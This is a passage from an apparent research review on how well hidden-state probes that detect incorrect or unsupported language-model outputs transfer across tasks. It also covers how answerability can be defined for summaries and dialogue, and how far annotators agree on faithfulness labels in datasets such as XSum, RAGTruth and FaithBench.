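With GPT-5's labels, the probe trained on six question sets keeps about three-quarters of its score when tested on XSum, whose summaries are about 21 words long. This is the most encouraging result for transfer from questions to summaries, but it does not hold on CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are more than twice as long. Training on summaries of chats helps no more than training on questions.

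### Layers and tokens

Some choices, such as which layer to probe, hardly matter on the training dataset but matter a lot elsewhere. Stacey and colleagues compared layers in six models, using SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA. When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, the average PRR was 0.59 at the middle layer and 0.55 at the last. When they were trained on summaries instead, it was 0.20 and 0.05. The exception was the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, which did best eight layers after the middle.

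A researcher who compares layers on only one dataset could easily miss this. In *Confidently Wrong*, the probes' scores rose early and then stayed level up to the final layer, which gave no reason to avoid the last layers. Slobodkin and colleagues read the last layer, and their probes might have transferred better from an earlier one. Lavi and colleagues' selection method happened to choose layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the depth that works best here.

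The choice of tokens has a similar effect. Across the six models, probes using the average over all response tokens and probes using only the last one had almost the same PRR within a dataset, 0.59 and 0.57. When trained on nine other datasets, both scored 0.27. They differed much only when trained on summaries, scoring 0.20 with the average and 0.08 with the last token.

For Llama and Gemma, Stacey and colleagues also tested probes on the last token of the prompt. These scored 0.46 when trained and tested on the same dataset and 0.07 after training on summaries, while probes on the average over the response scored 0.58 and 0.25. The model's state before it responds therefore predicts whether a short answer will be correct, but the prediction mostly fails when the probe was trained on a different task. Transfer was somewhat better with GPT-5's test labels, where Llama's prompt-token probe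 scored 0.23 after training on summaries.

The neural network probe's extra layers seem to add little. A linear probe trained with gradient descent scored 0.26 after training on summaries, about the same as the neural network. A linear probe fitted exactly, in one calculation, scored only 0.05. Reducing the hidden states to fewer directions before fitting raised this to 0.16, which suggests overfitting of the kind that Rathmayr and colleagues found in their grounding probes.

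### Hidden states, attention and compressed features

When Stacey and colleagues trained probes on nine other datasets, middle-layer hidden states and attention weights did about equally well, with PRRs of 0.29 and 0.28. After training on summaries alone, the PRR was 0.25 for hidden states and 0.13 for attention weights. Lookback ratios, which compare attention to the context with attention to the response, did badly. For Llama's short answers, their PRR fell from 0.27 when the probe was trained on the same dataset to 0.00 when it was trained on nine others. This probe was not quite the detector that Chuang and colleagues had tested, because Stacey and colleagues replaced the original classifier with linear regression to fit the continuous labels.

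A second controlled study agrees about lookback ratios but is less favourable to hidden states. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of feature on seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. They trained linear probes to predict whether an answer was correct. These are some of the AUROCs for Qwen3 8B on datasets the probe had not seen:

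| Feature | New dataset, same format | New dataset, new format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden state, last layer and last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hidden states, average of all layers and response tokens | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Differences between layers, plus entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Lookback ratios work best when the format stays the same but do little better than guessing when it changes, even though all the tasks still involve answering questions. The probe in the last row uses three numbers, two for how much the hidden states vary from layer to layer and one for how spread out the model's token probabilities are. It does worst of the four on familiar formats but almost as well on new ones. A probe with so few inputs can learn little that is specific to one format.

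Srey and colleagues warn that the ranking of individual features changed substantially on Gemma 3 12B. Probes using only one of the layer measures sometimes reversed their ranking of answers from one dataset to another. Neither hidden-state feature in the table uses a middle layer alone, so the study doesn't test the version that transferred best in ProbeDrift.

### Changing the correctness function

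The near-chance results on longer outputs depend heavily on AlignScore. Stacey and colleagues retrained Llama's probe with GPT-5's judgements as labels and tested all four combinations, though for longer outputs they did this only on PubmedQA:

| Training labels | Test labels | Same dataset | Nine others | Three summary sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
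| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

With GPT-5 in both roles, a probe trained only on summaries scores 0.46 on PubmedQA, two-thirds of the score of a probe trained on PubmedQA itself. With AlignScore in both roles, the same transfer scores 0.19. Depending on which result they saw, a reader could conclude that almost nothing carries over or that the transfer is a moderate success.

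The third row shows that the two sets of labels measure different things. A probe trained on PubmedQA with GPT-5's labels can't predict AlignScore on PubmedQA, even though only the scoring has changed. One possible reason is that AlignScore partly rewards elaboration. Some of Llama's answers include an explanation, while others are a bare "yes" or "no" and get low AlignScores. Stacey and colleagues note that telling the two kinds of answer apart isn't enough for good performance, so their probe must learn something more.

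GPT-5's labels aren't necessarily right either. The 0.46 could reflect correctness or a style that GPT-5 prefers in both summaries and medical answers. In a small check, one of the researchers recorded which response in each pair was better. On 50 pairs of XSum summaries, agreement with that person was 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.32 for AlignScore, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few pairs, the uncertainty ranges overlap. The check didn't include PubmedQA, where the choice of labels made the largest difference.

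The choice between AlignScore and GPT-5 matters less for short answers. On SciQ and TriviaQA, transfer from summaries scored 0.35 with AlignScore in both roles and 0.55 with GPT-5 in both.

Stacey and colleagues also report no results for transfer from questions to summaries, in which a probe trained on GPT-5's judgements of short answers would be used to rank summaries. This is the most obvious gap in their comparison. The last column of the table shows the opposite direction, where the probe is trained on summaries and tested on questions.

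### The signal within each dataset

Stacey and colleagues attribute the loss to a change in how hidden states relate to correctness. They argue that the hidden states still contain information about correctness in each dataset, but that a probe trained on other data relies on the wrong features.

Suppose that in one dataset the hidden states of correct responses average (2, 0) and those of incorrect ones average (0, 0), while in a second dataset the averages are (0, 2) and (0, 0). A linear probe can do well on either dataset if it is trained on that dataset. But a probe trained on the first has weights of about (1, 0), so its output barely depends on the second coordinate, which is the only one whose average differs between correct and incorrect responses in the second dataset.

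To test this explanation, they reduced Llama's layer-16 states to two directions chosen to predict AlignScore, then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on new responses. A correlation of 1 means both scores put the responses in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Tested on | Trained on same dataset | Trained on nine others | Trained on three summary sets |
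|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubmedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The model trained on nine datasets other than PubmedQA had a correlation of 0.62 on its training data, so it had found a pattern there. That pattern had no predictive value on PubmedQA, although a correlation of 0.35 is possible using PubmedQA's own states.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). They trained linear probes for correctness on seven datasets, including SQuAD and two sets of maths problems, and compared the probes' directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. Across all pairs, the correlation between similarity and transfer performance was 0.59.

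The title overstates this somewhat, because a similarity of 0.4 is far from zero for vectors with thousands of numbers. Azizian and colleagues give more convincing evidence in a further experiment, where they used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted combination of the directions from the other six. This combination still performed worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh dataset, so the six directions must miss part of that dataset's signal. Training on a mixture of the other datasets didn't solve the problem either.

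The results with GPT-5's labels, however, suggest another cause. If AlignScore gives higher scores to explanations on PubmedQA and to matching facts on SciQ, then the label means something different in each dataset. A probe would then fail to transfer even if the model represented correctness the same way in both. Repeating the analysis of hidden states with GPT-5's labels would help to distinguish the two causes.

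Summaries and questions need different instructions, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions alone can change a truth direction. For some factual tasks, adding an instruction to judge correctness produced a direction almost orthogonal to the original in early and middle layers. Part of the drop in probe performance from questions to summaries could therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

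### Separating task, domain and length

Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that task, response length, domain and difficulty tend to change together in their comparison. Averaging over several datasets reduces the influence of any one dataset but can't separate these factors.

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) partly tests the effect of domain because it keeps the task fixed. Six models answered questions from an Arabic translation of TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and from HalluScore, another Arabic question set. A detector predicted whether GPT-4o would label an answer as hallucinated, using token probabilities and measures of how hidden states and attention changed from layer to layer.

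Detectors trained on HalluScore had an average AUROC of 0.68 on the translated TruthfulQA, compared with 0.75 for detectors trained on the translated TruthfulQA itself. Those TruthfulQA-trained detectors averaged 0.70 on HalluScore, slightly above the 0.68 of detectors trained on HalluScore. Alansari and colleagues attribute this to cleaner training data in TruthfulQA.

But the test on HalluScore is weak. For three of the six models, the F1 scores exactly match those of a detector that flags all 206 test answers, which implies that only 9, 12 and 16 of those answers were not hallucinated. For Phi-4-mini, the rise from 0.57 to 0.72 seems to depend on the ranking of nine answers. The loss of 0.07 in the first direction is more reliable. It suggests that a new set of questions lowers performance moderately when the task and language stay the same, though these compressed features may also transfer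 better than the raw hidden states in ProbeDrift.

Length could matter because ProbeDrift gives each response one label and one prediction, even if the response is a 54-word summary with four correct claims and one false one. Stacey and colleagues also tested the token-level probes of Obeso and colleagues, treating each whole output as a single item. PRR was between −0.05 and 0.01 on the three longer sets, although these probes had worked well on individual names and dates in much longer answers.

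Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from their seven datasets, then used them to score individual claims from longer texts about people, books, cities and similar subjects. A language model split each text into claims and labelled each claim true or false. On Qwen3 8B, the probes that used compressed features were among the best methods. On Gemma and Llama, methods that needed no training often did as well or better, and some combinations of feature and subject performed close to chance.

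Even a simple uncertainty measure, the average entropy of Qwen's token probabilities, reached an AUROC of 0.68 on claims, whereas token probability was useless for ranking whole outputs in ProbeDrift. The models, prompts and labels also differ, so the unit of scoring may not be the only reason for the difference. Scoring individual claims from the XSum and CNN/DailyMail summaries with ProbeDrift's existing probes would show how much of the loss comes from giving each summary a single score.

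## What could make an open-ended request unanswerable

To test an answerability probe on summaries or dialogue, researchers need to label some requests as unanswerable, so they must first decide what would make a request such as "Summarise this" unanswerable. The label could depend on whether the context fully supports any acceptable response, on how much of the needed information it supplies, or on the claims in the model's response. The Harwick library passage shows how far these definitions differ.

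### No supported response

The most direct extension of the extractive definition treats a short answer as one kind of acceptable response. A request is then unanswerable if the context doesn't fully support any acceptable response. If *A*(*q*) is the set of acceptable responses to request *q*, and *S*(*c*) is the set of responses whose every claim the context *c* supports, the request is unanswerable when the two sets have no member in common:

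$$A(q) \cap S(c) = \varnothing$$

This fits extractive questions well. "Who reads at the story hour?" is unanswerable because an acceptable response has to identify the reader, and the passage supports no such response. "When did the library reopen?" is answerable because the passage supports "in March 2019".

Annotators still have to decide how much inference counts as support. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) examined 150 questions from *CoQA*, their collection of conversations about short passages, and found that 27.2% had no wording in common with the evidence and needed common sense or similar reasoning. One question asks whether a character was loud and boisterous, and the evidence is that he put his feet down as softly as a cat. CoQA counts such questions as answerable. By the same standard, "Is the library open on Mondays?" is answerable from the Harwick passage, which lists only Tuesday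 to Saturday as opening days.

The request "Summarise this" is almost always answerable. The passage fully supports the summary "The Harwick library reopened in 2019 and has a story hour on Saturdays", and nearly every other passage supports some acceptable summary too. The exceptions are unusual, such as an empty passage or a request for a 500-word summary of this 45-word one. If all 1,000 requests in a test set are answerable, a researcher can count a probe's false alarms but can't compute AUROC, which is calculated from both answerable and unanswerable requests.

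The usual way of creating unanswerable examples is to remove the needed information, but this doesn't make a request for a summary unanswerable either. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use retrieved documents, creates its cases of insufficient evidence by withholding the relevant documents. Deleting the story hour from the Harwick passage makes "When is the story hour?" unanswerable, but a model can still summarise the shorter passage.

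A request for a summary can be unanswerable if it names a topic that the passage doesn't cover, as in "Summarise the library's history before 2010". The request for reviews of Mallorcan hotels that Joren and colleagues describe may be unanswerable for the same reason. Datasets for query-focused summarisation, in which a model summarises a document with respect to a question, might supply test cases. One of them, Debatepedia, would first need new labels for its pairs of query and document. *Domain Adaptation with Pre-trained Transformers for Query Focused Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) reports that most of the dataset's queries have little to do with the reference summaries, so a model could score well against those references while ignoring the query.

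### Why "the passage doesn't say" can't count

The definition works only if *A*(*q*) excludes refusals. The passage supports the reply "The passage doesn't say who reads", and a user would probably want that reply. But if it counted as an acceptable response, every question would have a supported response, so no question would be unanswerable.

The same reply can still count as correct when scoring a model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) adds "Not enough information", "Cannot answer" and "Do not know" to the valid answers for unanswerable questions in QuAC, another collection of conversational questions. This isn't circular because annotators had already decided which questions were unanswerable, and the list of valid answers can't be used to decide that.

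"Acceptable" therefore has to mean that the response gives the user what they asked for. A bare refusal is easy to judge this way, but a mixed reply is harder, such as "There is a story hour every Saturday at ten, but the passage doesn't name the reader." That reply doesn't answer "Who reads at the story hour?" but is a good response to "Tell me about the story hour." When the family asks whether to take their children, the label depends on whether they want a recommendation or just the relevant facts, because the passage contains the facts but doesn't support a recommendation.

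### The share of needed information

Answerability could instead be a matter of degree, measured as the share of needed pieces of information that the context supplies:

$$a(q, c) = \frac{\text{number of needed pieces that } c \text{ supplies}}{\text{number of needed pieces}}$$

An extractive question usually needs one piece, so its score is 0 or 1 and agrees with the previous definition. "Who reads at the story hour?" scores 0 and "When did the library reopen?" scores 1. The family's question needs several pieces, and two annotators might list them differently:

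| Needed information | In the passage? | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the library open on Saturday? | Yes | Listed | Listed |
| Is there anything for children? | Yes | Listed | Listed |
| When is it? | Yes | Listed | Listed |
| What ages is it for? | No | Not listed | Listed |
| Do families have to book? | No | Not listed | Listed |
| Score | | 3/3 = 1 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The annotators agree about what the passage contains and disagree only about what the family needs to know, which can't be determined from the passage or the request.

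The score can also change when the annotators agree on the needs. If B splits "When is it?" into the day and the time, the score rises to 4/6, or about 0.67. If B keeps the original five items but gives the children's ages three times the weight of each other item, the score falls to 3/7, or about 0.43.

For "Summarise this", the score depends on where the list of needs comes from. If the annotator bases the list on the passage's main points, the passage supplies everything on it and the score is always 1. If the annotator lists what visitors generally want to know about a library, the score is lower because the passage doesn't give the address. But a good summary of this passage doesn't need an address, so a low score wouldn't mean the request is hard to fulfil.

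A yes-or-no label requires a cut-off on this score, and researchers have put it at opposite ends of the scale. Lajewska and Balog (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*, aim to predict whether the retrieved passages answer a question at least partially, so any score above 0 counts as answerable. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, points out that Joren and colleagues label a context insufficient if it covers only part of what is needed, so any score below 1 counts as insufficient. The family's question, with B's score of 0.6, is answerable under the first rule but not the second. A probe trained on labels from one rule and tested on labels from the other could appear to transfer badly even if it tracked coverage perfectly.

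### Combining judgements about sentences

Lajewska and Balog studied information-seeking conversations, where an answer may be spread over several sentences or passages. Annotators had already marked "information nuggets", the smallest pieces of relevant information, in passages retrieved for each question. A sentence counts as containing part of the answer if it overlaps with a nugget. Lajewska and Balog trained a text classifier on these labels to score each sentence. They combined the sentence scores into a score for each passage, then combined the passage scores into one for a set of three passages, using either the maximum or the mean at each step.

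Suppose the classifier gives the three Harwick sentences scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8 for the family's question. The maximum is 0.8, above the cut-off of 0.5 that Lajewska and Balog used, and the mean is 0.3, above their cut-off of 0.25, so the question counts as answerable by either measure. If the passage had seven more irrelevant sentences, each scoring 0.05, the mean would fall to 0.125 and the question would count as unanswerable by that measure, although the passage still contained the same information.

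The maximum doesn't have this problem, but it would be just as high if the passage met only one of the family's needs. Neither method measures coverage, which would require determining whether two sentences supply the same piece of information or different ones.

The best combination tested took the maximum within each passage and the mean across passages, and it was right 89.1% of the time. That is barely better than calling every test set answerable, which would be right 88.9% of the time because 4,035 of the 4,539 sets are answerable. All the test sets also come from only 38 questions.

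Lajewska and Balog also added training examples from SQuAD 2.0. This raised accuracy on single sentences from 75.2% to 77.9% but lowered the best result on sets of passages from 89.1% to 84.8%. Lajewska and Balog suggest that SQuAD's short answers led the classifier to overlook answers spread over several sentences. If so, labels from extractive questions may not be enough for open-ended ones. But nearly all the passage sets in the test data are answerable, so accuracy would also drop if the classifier had become more likely to call any set unanswerable.

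They acknowledge that a binary label is a simplification and propose a scale from unanswerable through partially answerable to fully answerable, with an explicit list of the parts of each answer. They knew of no information-seeking dataset with such a list.

### Partially answerable questions

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a "partially answerable" class between answerable and unanswerable. The benchmark has 842 tasks from 110 conversations, in which annotators talked to a system that retrieves documents, and they corrected its replies. A question is answerable if the passages answer it fully, partially answerable if they answer only part of it, and unanswerable if they answer none of it.

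The middle class is easy to apply to one of their examples, a user who asks whether they are eligible for a driving licence and how to apply, because the question has two explicit parts. It is harder to apply to "What's the policy on vacation days?", which they call a summarisation question, because whether the passages answer it fully depends on what a complete policy should contain. Katsis and colleagues consider a reference response complete if it includes all the relevant information in the passages, so their standard can't show what the passages lack.

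Their scoring also treats the middle class the same as the answerable one. For questions in either class, a complete refusal gets zero and any other response gets its usual quality score. For unanswerable questions, a refusal gets full marks and any other response gets zero.

MTRAG is a natural choice for testing an answerability direction on dialogue, but in its simplest setting a probe could score perfectly by detecting an empty context. In that setting, Katsis and colleagues supply the passages that annotators marked as relevant, and unanswerable questions come with no passages. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a competition entry on multi-turn responses, describes skipping generation for questions with an empty context.

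Using the setting that supplies five retrieved passages with every question would avoid this, but some labels would then be wrong. The best search method's top five passages included, on average, only 52% of the relevant ones, so many questions labeled "answerable" would lack some of the text that made them answerable. Someone would have to relabel each question based on the passages actually supplied.

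Other recent work divides partial context in different ways:

- *MARA* (2026), a system for answering questions about documents, asks a model to choose between sufficient, partially sufficient and insufficient. Context that lacks "critical details" is partially sufficient, while context that lacks "key facts" is insufficient. The age range for the story hour could be either.
- *S2G-RAG* (2026) asks a model for a yes-or-no verdict and a list of missing items. This describes the gap, but doesn't give the share of information that the context supplies.
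- *The RAT* (2026) counts documents instead of facts, so retrieval is partial if it finds some but not all of the relevant documents. It notes that a model may still be able to answer correctly from these.

Mohammadi comes closest to providing the list that Lajewska and Balog wanted, by writing questions with three explicit parts. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the university requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. The reference material covers one, two or all three parts. Coverage is easy to compute here only because the needs are explicit in the question, unlike in "Summarise this" or the family's question.

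### Labels for the response instead of the request

Annotators can avoid deciding what a request needs by instead labelling whether the source supports each claim in the response. This measures grounding, so the label depends on what the model wrote. If two models summarise the Harwick passage and only one adds the café, their summaries get different labels even though the request and passage are the same.

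The label can also conflict with answerability on a simple question. "When did the library reopen?" is answerable, but the response "2018" is labeled unsupported even though it is true.

Mohammadi's pilot shows how much grounding labels can vary while coverage stays fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered 30 cases, five times each, under two prompts. One prompt only introduced the reference material. The other also included an instruction to answer only from that material and to point out any part the material didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the responses.

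| Model | Told to use only the material? | Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | Covered parts with an added unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 71% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 90% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 6% | 8% |

Both conditions use the same questions and material, so a label for coverage would not change between them, but the grounding labels change almost completely. The grounding labels also vary by subject. Claude filled 40% of the gaps in questions about a family's rights and 97% in questions about automating job applications, although both had the same pattern of gaps.

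Without the extra instruction, missing information is a useful predictor of unsupported claims (71% versus 25%), so an answerability signal that carried over to these requests could help predict grounding. With the instruction, this relationship disappears, and it reverses according to a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. That judge found added claims in 17% of Claude's covered parts and 19% of Llama's, compared with unsupported claims in 2% and 9% of the uncovered parts.

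Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. For example, "many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no". As with the summary about national parks, a signal of missing information would not catch this error. The study is small and one person wrote all the cases, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the change.

Labelling claims doesn't settle how to treat refusals either. Mohammadi also tried RAGAS, an automatic measure of the share of statements that the context supports. RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the context doesn't contain that statement, so it penalised models for correctly saying that information was missing.

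### "No answer" in QuAC and CoQA

In two older collections, the labels for conversational questions depend on how people produced the conversations. *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) paired a "student", who saw only the heading of a Wikipedia section and the article's opening paragraph, with a "teacher", who had the full section. The student asked questions, and the teacher replied with a span from the section or marked "no answer". About 20% of questions were marked "no answer".

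In CoQA, both the questioner and the answerer could read the passage, and only 1.3% of the questions were unanswerable, which the answerer marked "unknown". *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021) attributes this low share to the set-up, since people who can read a passage rarely ask for something it lacks. The share of unanswerable questions therefore depends on how the dialogue is set up. CoQA is also a poor source of training data for unanswerable questions because it has so few of them. In *Multi-Type Conversational Question-Answer Generation with Closed-ended and Unanswerable Questions* (2022), a system trained on CoQA scored zero on CoQA's unanswerable questions.

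QuAC looks more promising for finding an answerability direction that applies to open-ended requests. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) found that QuAC's unanswerable questions mostly ask for missing information, whereas SQuAD 2.0 has more questions that imitate a confused questioner. Of 100 sampled QuAC questions, 54 asked for something other than a simple fact, such as "What was her childhood like?"

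QuAC has no class for partial answers. If a question asked about someone's childhood, the worker answering it could select a single sentence about it, and the question then counted as answerable. For the validation and test questions, Choi and colleagues collected five annotations each and accepted "no answer" only if a majority chose it, because some workers were marking everything that way. If two of the five annotations were "no answer", the researchers removed those two and kept only the spans. This rule protects against careless work, but it hides borderline cases, where a graded label would be most useful.

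### Context that builds up over turns

In about 11% of the sampled QuAC questions, the student asks whether there is anything else to know. These questions are the closest to "Summarise this", since almost any remaining fact will do. They also show, as single questions can't, that answerability can depend on the earlier conversation, because a good answer must not repeat what the teacher has already mentioned. For example, "Is there anything else interesting about the library?" is answerable early in a conversation about the Harwick passage, but unanswerable once the teacher has covered the repairs, the reading room, the opening days and the story hour.

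Earlier turns can also supply information. If the parents mention that their children are three and five, a later response can use those ages even though they aren't in the passage. Katsis and colleagues count a reference response as faithful if the passages or the earlier turns support it.

That rule is risky when earlier turns include the model's mistakes. Suppose the model invents the café in its first reply and the parents then ask, "Can we have lunch there?" The conversation supports the café's existence even though the passage doesn't. In MTRAG, annotators corrected the replies during the conversation, so few such mistakes should remain. Nobody corrects the replies in ordinary use, so an annotator judging those conversations has to decide whether the model's own statements count as evidence.

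Understanding a conversation often requires shared knowledge or surroundings that a transcript lacks, as Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz (2026) note in *Do we need to answer that question?*, a study of 60 transcribed British dialogues. However, they use "answerability" to mean whether the later conversation answers a question. On their three-point scale, a partial answer and a participant's admission of not knowing get the same score. Their labels record what the speakers went on to say, so they can't be used as labels for whether the context was sufficient.

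### Clarifying questions, small talk and opinions

Sometimes a request is unanswerable because it leaves out necessary information. If the documents cover three libraries, "When does the library open?" is unclear, and adding a fourth library's opening hours would make it less clear. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a successor to MTRAG, therefore adds a class for underspecified questions. The correct response is to ask the user for more information. If the question has two or three possible meanings, the response should also include a short answer for each. If it has more, the response can list the options or just ask what the user means.

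Requests that call for a clarifying question don't fit the other definitions well. "Which library do you mean?" contains no claims, so there is nothing for the context to support. If clarifying questions counted as acceptable responses, every request would be answerable, just as it would be if "the passage doesn't say" counted. A coverage score would have to include information that only the user can supply.

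*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* reports that underspecified questions, which made up 78 of the 507 tasks, are also the most difficult class for models. Rosenthal and colleagues found that models tend to assume one plausible meaning and answer that. The answer may be fully grounded in one of the documents, and then neither a claim-level check nor a signal of missing facts would reveal the problem.

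Answerability doesn't apply to small talk. A user who writes "Thank you" needs no information, so the coverage score is undefined (0/0). Katsis and colleagues put such turns in a separate "conversational" class and excluded the ten conversational tasks from their experiments. *NC-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational ability, also separates turns by type, with one pattern for questions that a document supports and another for those it doesn't.

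Whether a question of opinion is answerable depends on whether a reported opinion counts as an answer. MTRAG includes questions that ask for the model's view, such as which colour of car is best. A passage can't establish that red is best, but it can support the claim that one driver prefers red. Similarly, if a visitor's review praising the Harwick reading room were added, it would support "One visitor found it beautiful" but not "Yes, it's beautiful." Annotators who label every question of taste unanswerable, as SelfAware does, would give the same label with or without the review.

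### Permission to use general knowledge

If the parents ask "What should we bring for the children?", the passage doesn't contain the answer, but almost any model could use background knowledge to suggest a drink and a change of clothes. The request is therefore unanswerable only if the model may use nothing but the passage. In the first definition, permitting background knowledge *K* enlarges the set of supported responses from *S*(*c*) to *S*(*c*, *K*).

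This makes the label depend on whose knowledge counts. If the model's own knowledge counts, the same request can be answerable for one model and unanswerable for another, so answerability is no longer a property of the input. If common knowledge counts, annotators have to agree on what is common. CoQA's annotators relied on common knowledge when they inferred a character's manner from his quiet steps. *S2G-RAG* excludes outside knowledge by instructing its judge to mark the context insufficient even if the judge could supply the answer itself.

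Many prompts leave unclear whether the model may go beyond the reference material. In Mohammadi's first condition, the prompt introduced that material without forbidding other sources, yet an added claim counted as unsupported even if it was true. A user who wanted general advice might have welcomed some of those claims. The instruction in the second condition removed the ambiguity, and a test of an answerability probe would need to do the same. In dialogue, one instruction at the start may not be enough, since a user can begin by asking only about a document and later add, "What do you think yourself?" The labels would then have to record which sources the model may use at each turn.

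## How labels for open-ended text are made and how far annotators agree

The probes for summaries, dialogue and long answers were trained on judgements of whether a source supports a response. These judgements may come from paid annotators, researchers or other language models, and the labelling rules differ between datasets. A low score can therefore reflect poor labels as well as a poor probe, and a probe can score well by learning the rules of one dataset.

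### XSum and RAGTruth

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports an early annotation study of 500 BBC articles from XSum. Each article had five one-sentence summaries, four from now-obsolete systems and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators marked the words in each summary that the article didn't support. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.67 to 0.73. Annotators then searched the web to judge whether the summaries with unsupported content were true, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.91. They agreed more about truth than about support, but judging truth took only one answer per summary, while judging support required choosing exact words.

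XSum's reference summaries are the opening sentences that journalists wrote for the articles, and they often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. All three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported in 76.9% of these summaries. Automatic scoring against such a reference, as with AlignScore in ProbeDrift, can therefore penalise a model's summary for leaving out information the model never saw.

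Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects for *RAGTruth*. For each of 17,790 responses, two annotators independently marked the unsupported spans, and a third reviewed the response if the first two differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. If each flagged 43% of responses, the share flagged in the whole corpus, they would agree on 51% by chance, so 91.8% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83.

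That is good agreement, but Niu and colleagues don't report it separately for questions, data-to-text and summaries, and it may well differ between them. *FEQA* (2020) reports that annotators agreed less about XSum's heavily reworded summaries than about CNN/DailyMail summaries, which mostly copied the article.

Niu and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported even if it might be true, and tagged such spans so that others could handle them differently. They also tagged spans in which a model had treated an empty data field as "no", such as by stating that a restaurant has no wifi when the record leaves that field blank.

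| Task | Unsupported spans | Possibly true | From an empty field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 2,927 | 29% | Not applicable |
| Data-to-text | 9,290 | 10% | 18% |
| Summaries | 2,072 | 8% | Not applicable |

The label "unsupported" thus covers a different mix of content in each task. A probe trained on RAGTruth's answers learns from many additions that may be true, but summaries contain few of them. The rule for empty fields accounts for an even larger share of unsupported spans for some models, including 209 of GPT-4's 354 in data-to-text.

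### Classes for doubtful content

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) added two classes for cases that a yes-or-no label handles badly. Unsupported content is "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning backs it up and a reader would accept it. It is "questionable" if the verdict depends on who is judging. Everything else that the passage doesn't support is "unwanted". Eleven annotators, most of them experts in detecting unsupported content, labelled 660 summaries by ten models. Two or three annotators read each summary, and its overall label was the worst given to any of its spans.

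Agreement depends on how the classes are grouped. Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.748 for the two clear classes, consistent and unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when benign content counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third class. These figures seem to come from after annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. However, the summaries were unusually hard to label because Bao and colleagues chose ones on which automatic detectors disagreed.

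The grouping also changes which models look reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted content in 49% of these summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. If questionable and benign content also count, its rate rises to 84%, tied for seventh lowest.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, considered FaithBench's two extra classes too vague and replaced them with stricter definitions. Let *D* be the source document, *E* external knowledge and *s* a sentence of the summary. The sentence is "Out-Dependent" if the document alone doesn't imply it but the document and external knowledge together do:

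$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad D \cup E \vDash s$$

One summary in the VeriGray dataset states that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The source article mentions only his green jackets, so a reader has to know that the winner of the Masters receives one. Annotators who labeled a sentence as needing such outside knowledge had to cite a web page that confirmed it. A separate class, "Ambiguous", is for sentences whose label depends on how one reads the grammar.

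Of VeriGray's 2,044 sentences, about 74% were supported, 15% unsupported, 9% Out-Dependent and less than 1% ambiguous. With yes-or-no labels, the Out-Dependent sentences would have to count as either supported or unsupported, so the unsupported share could be 15% or 24%. This choice matters most for strong models. Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were clearly unsupported, but another 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous.

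Stricter definitions don't end disagreements over labels. In one FaithBench passage, Turkey claims that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changes this to Syrian airspace. All of FaithBench's annotators labelled the change "unwanted". Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because "its" could refer to either country, but the original annotators seem to be right, since Turkey is unlikely to order a jet out of Syria's airspace. Ding and colleagues report no agreement figure for their own labels.

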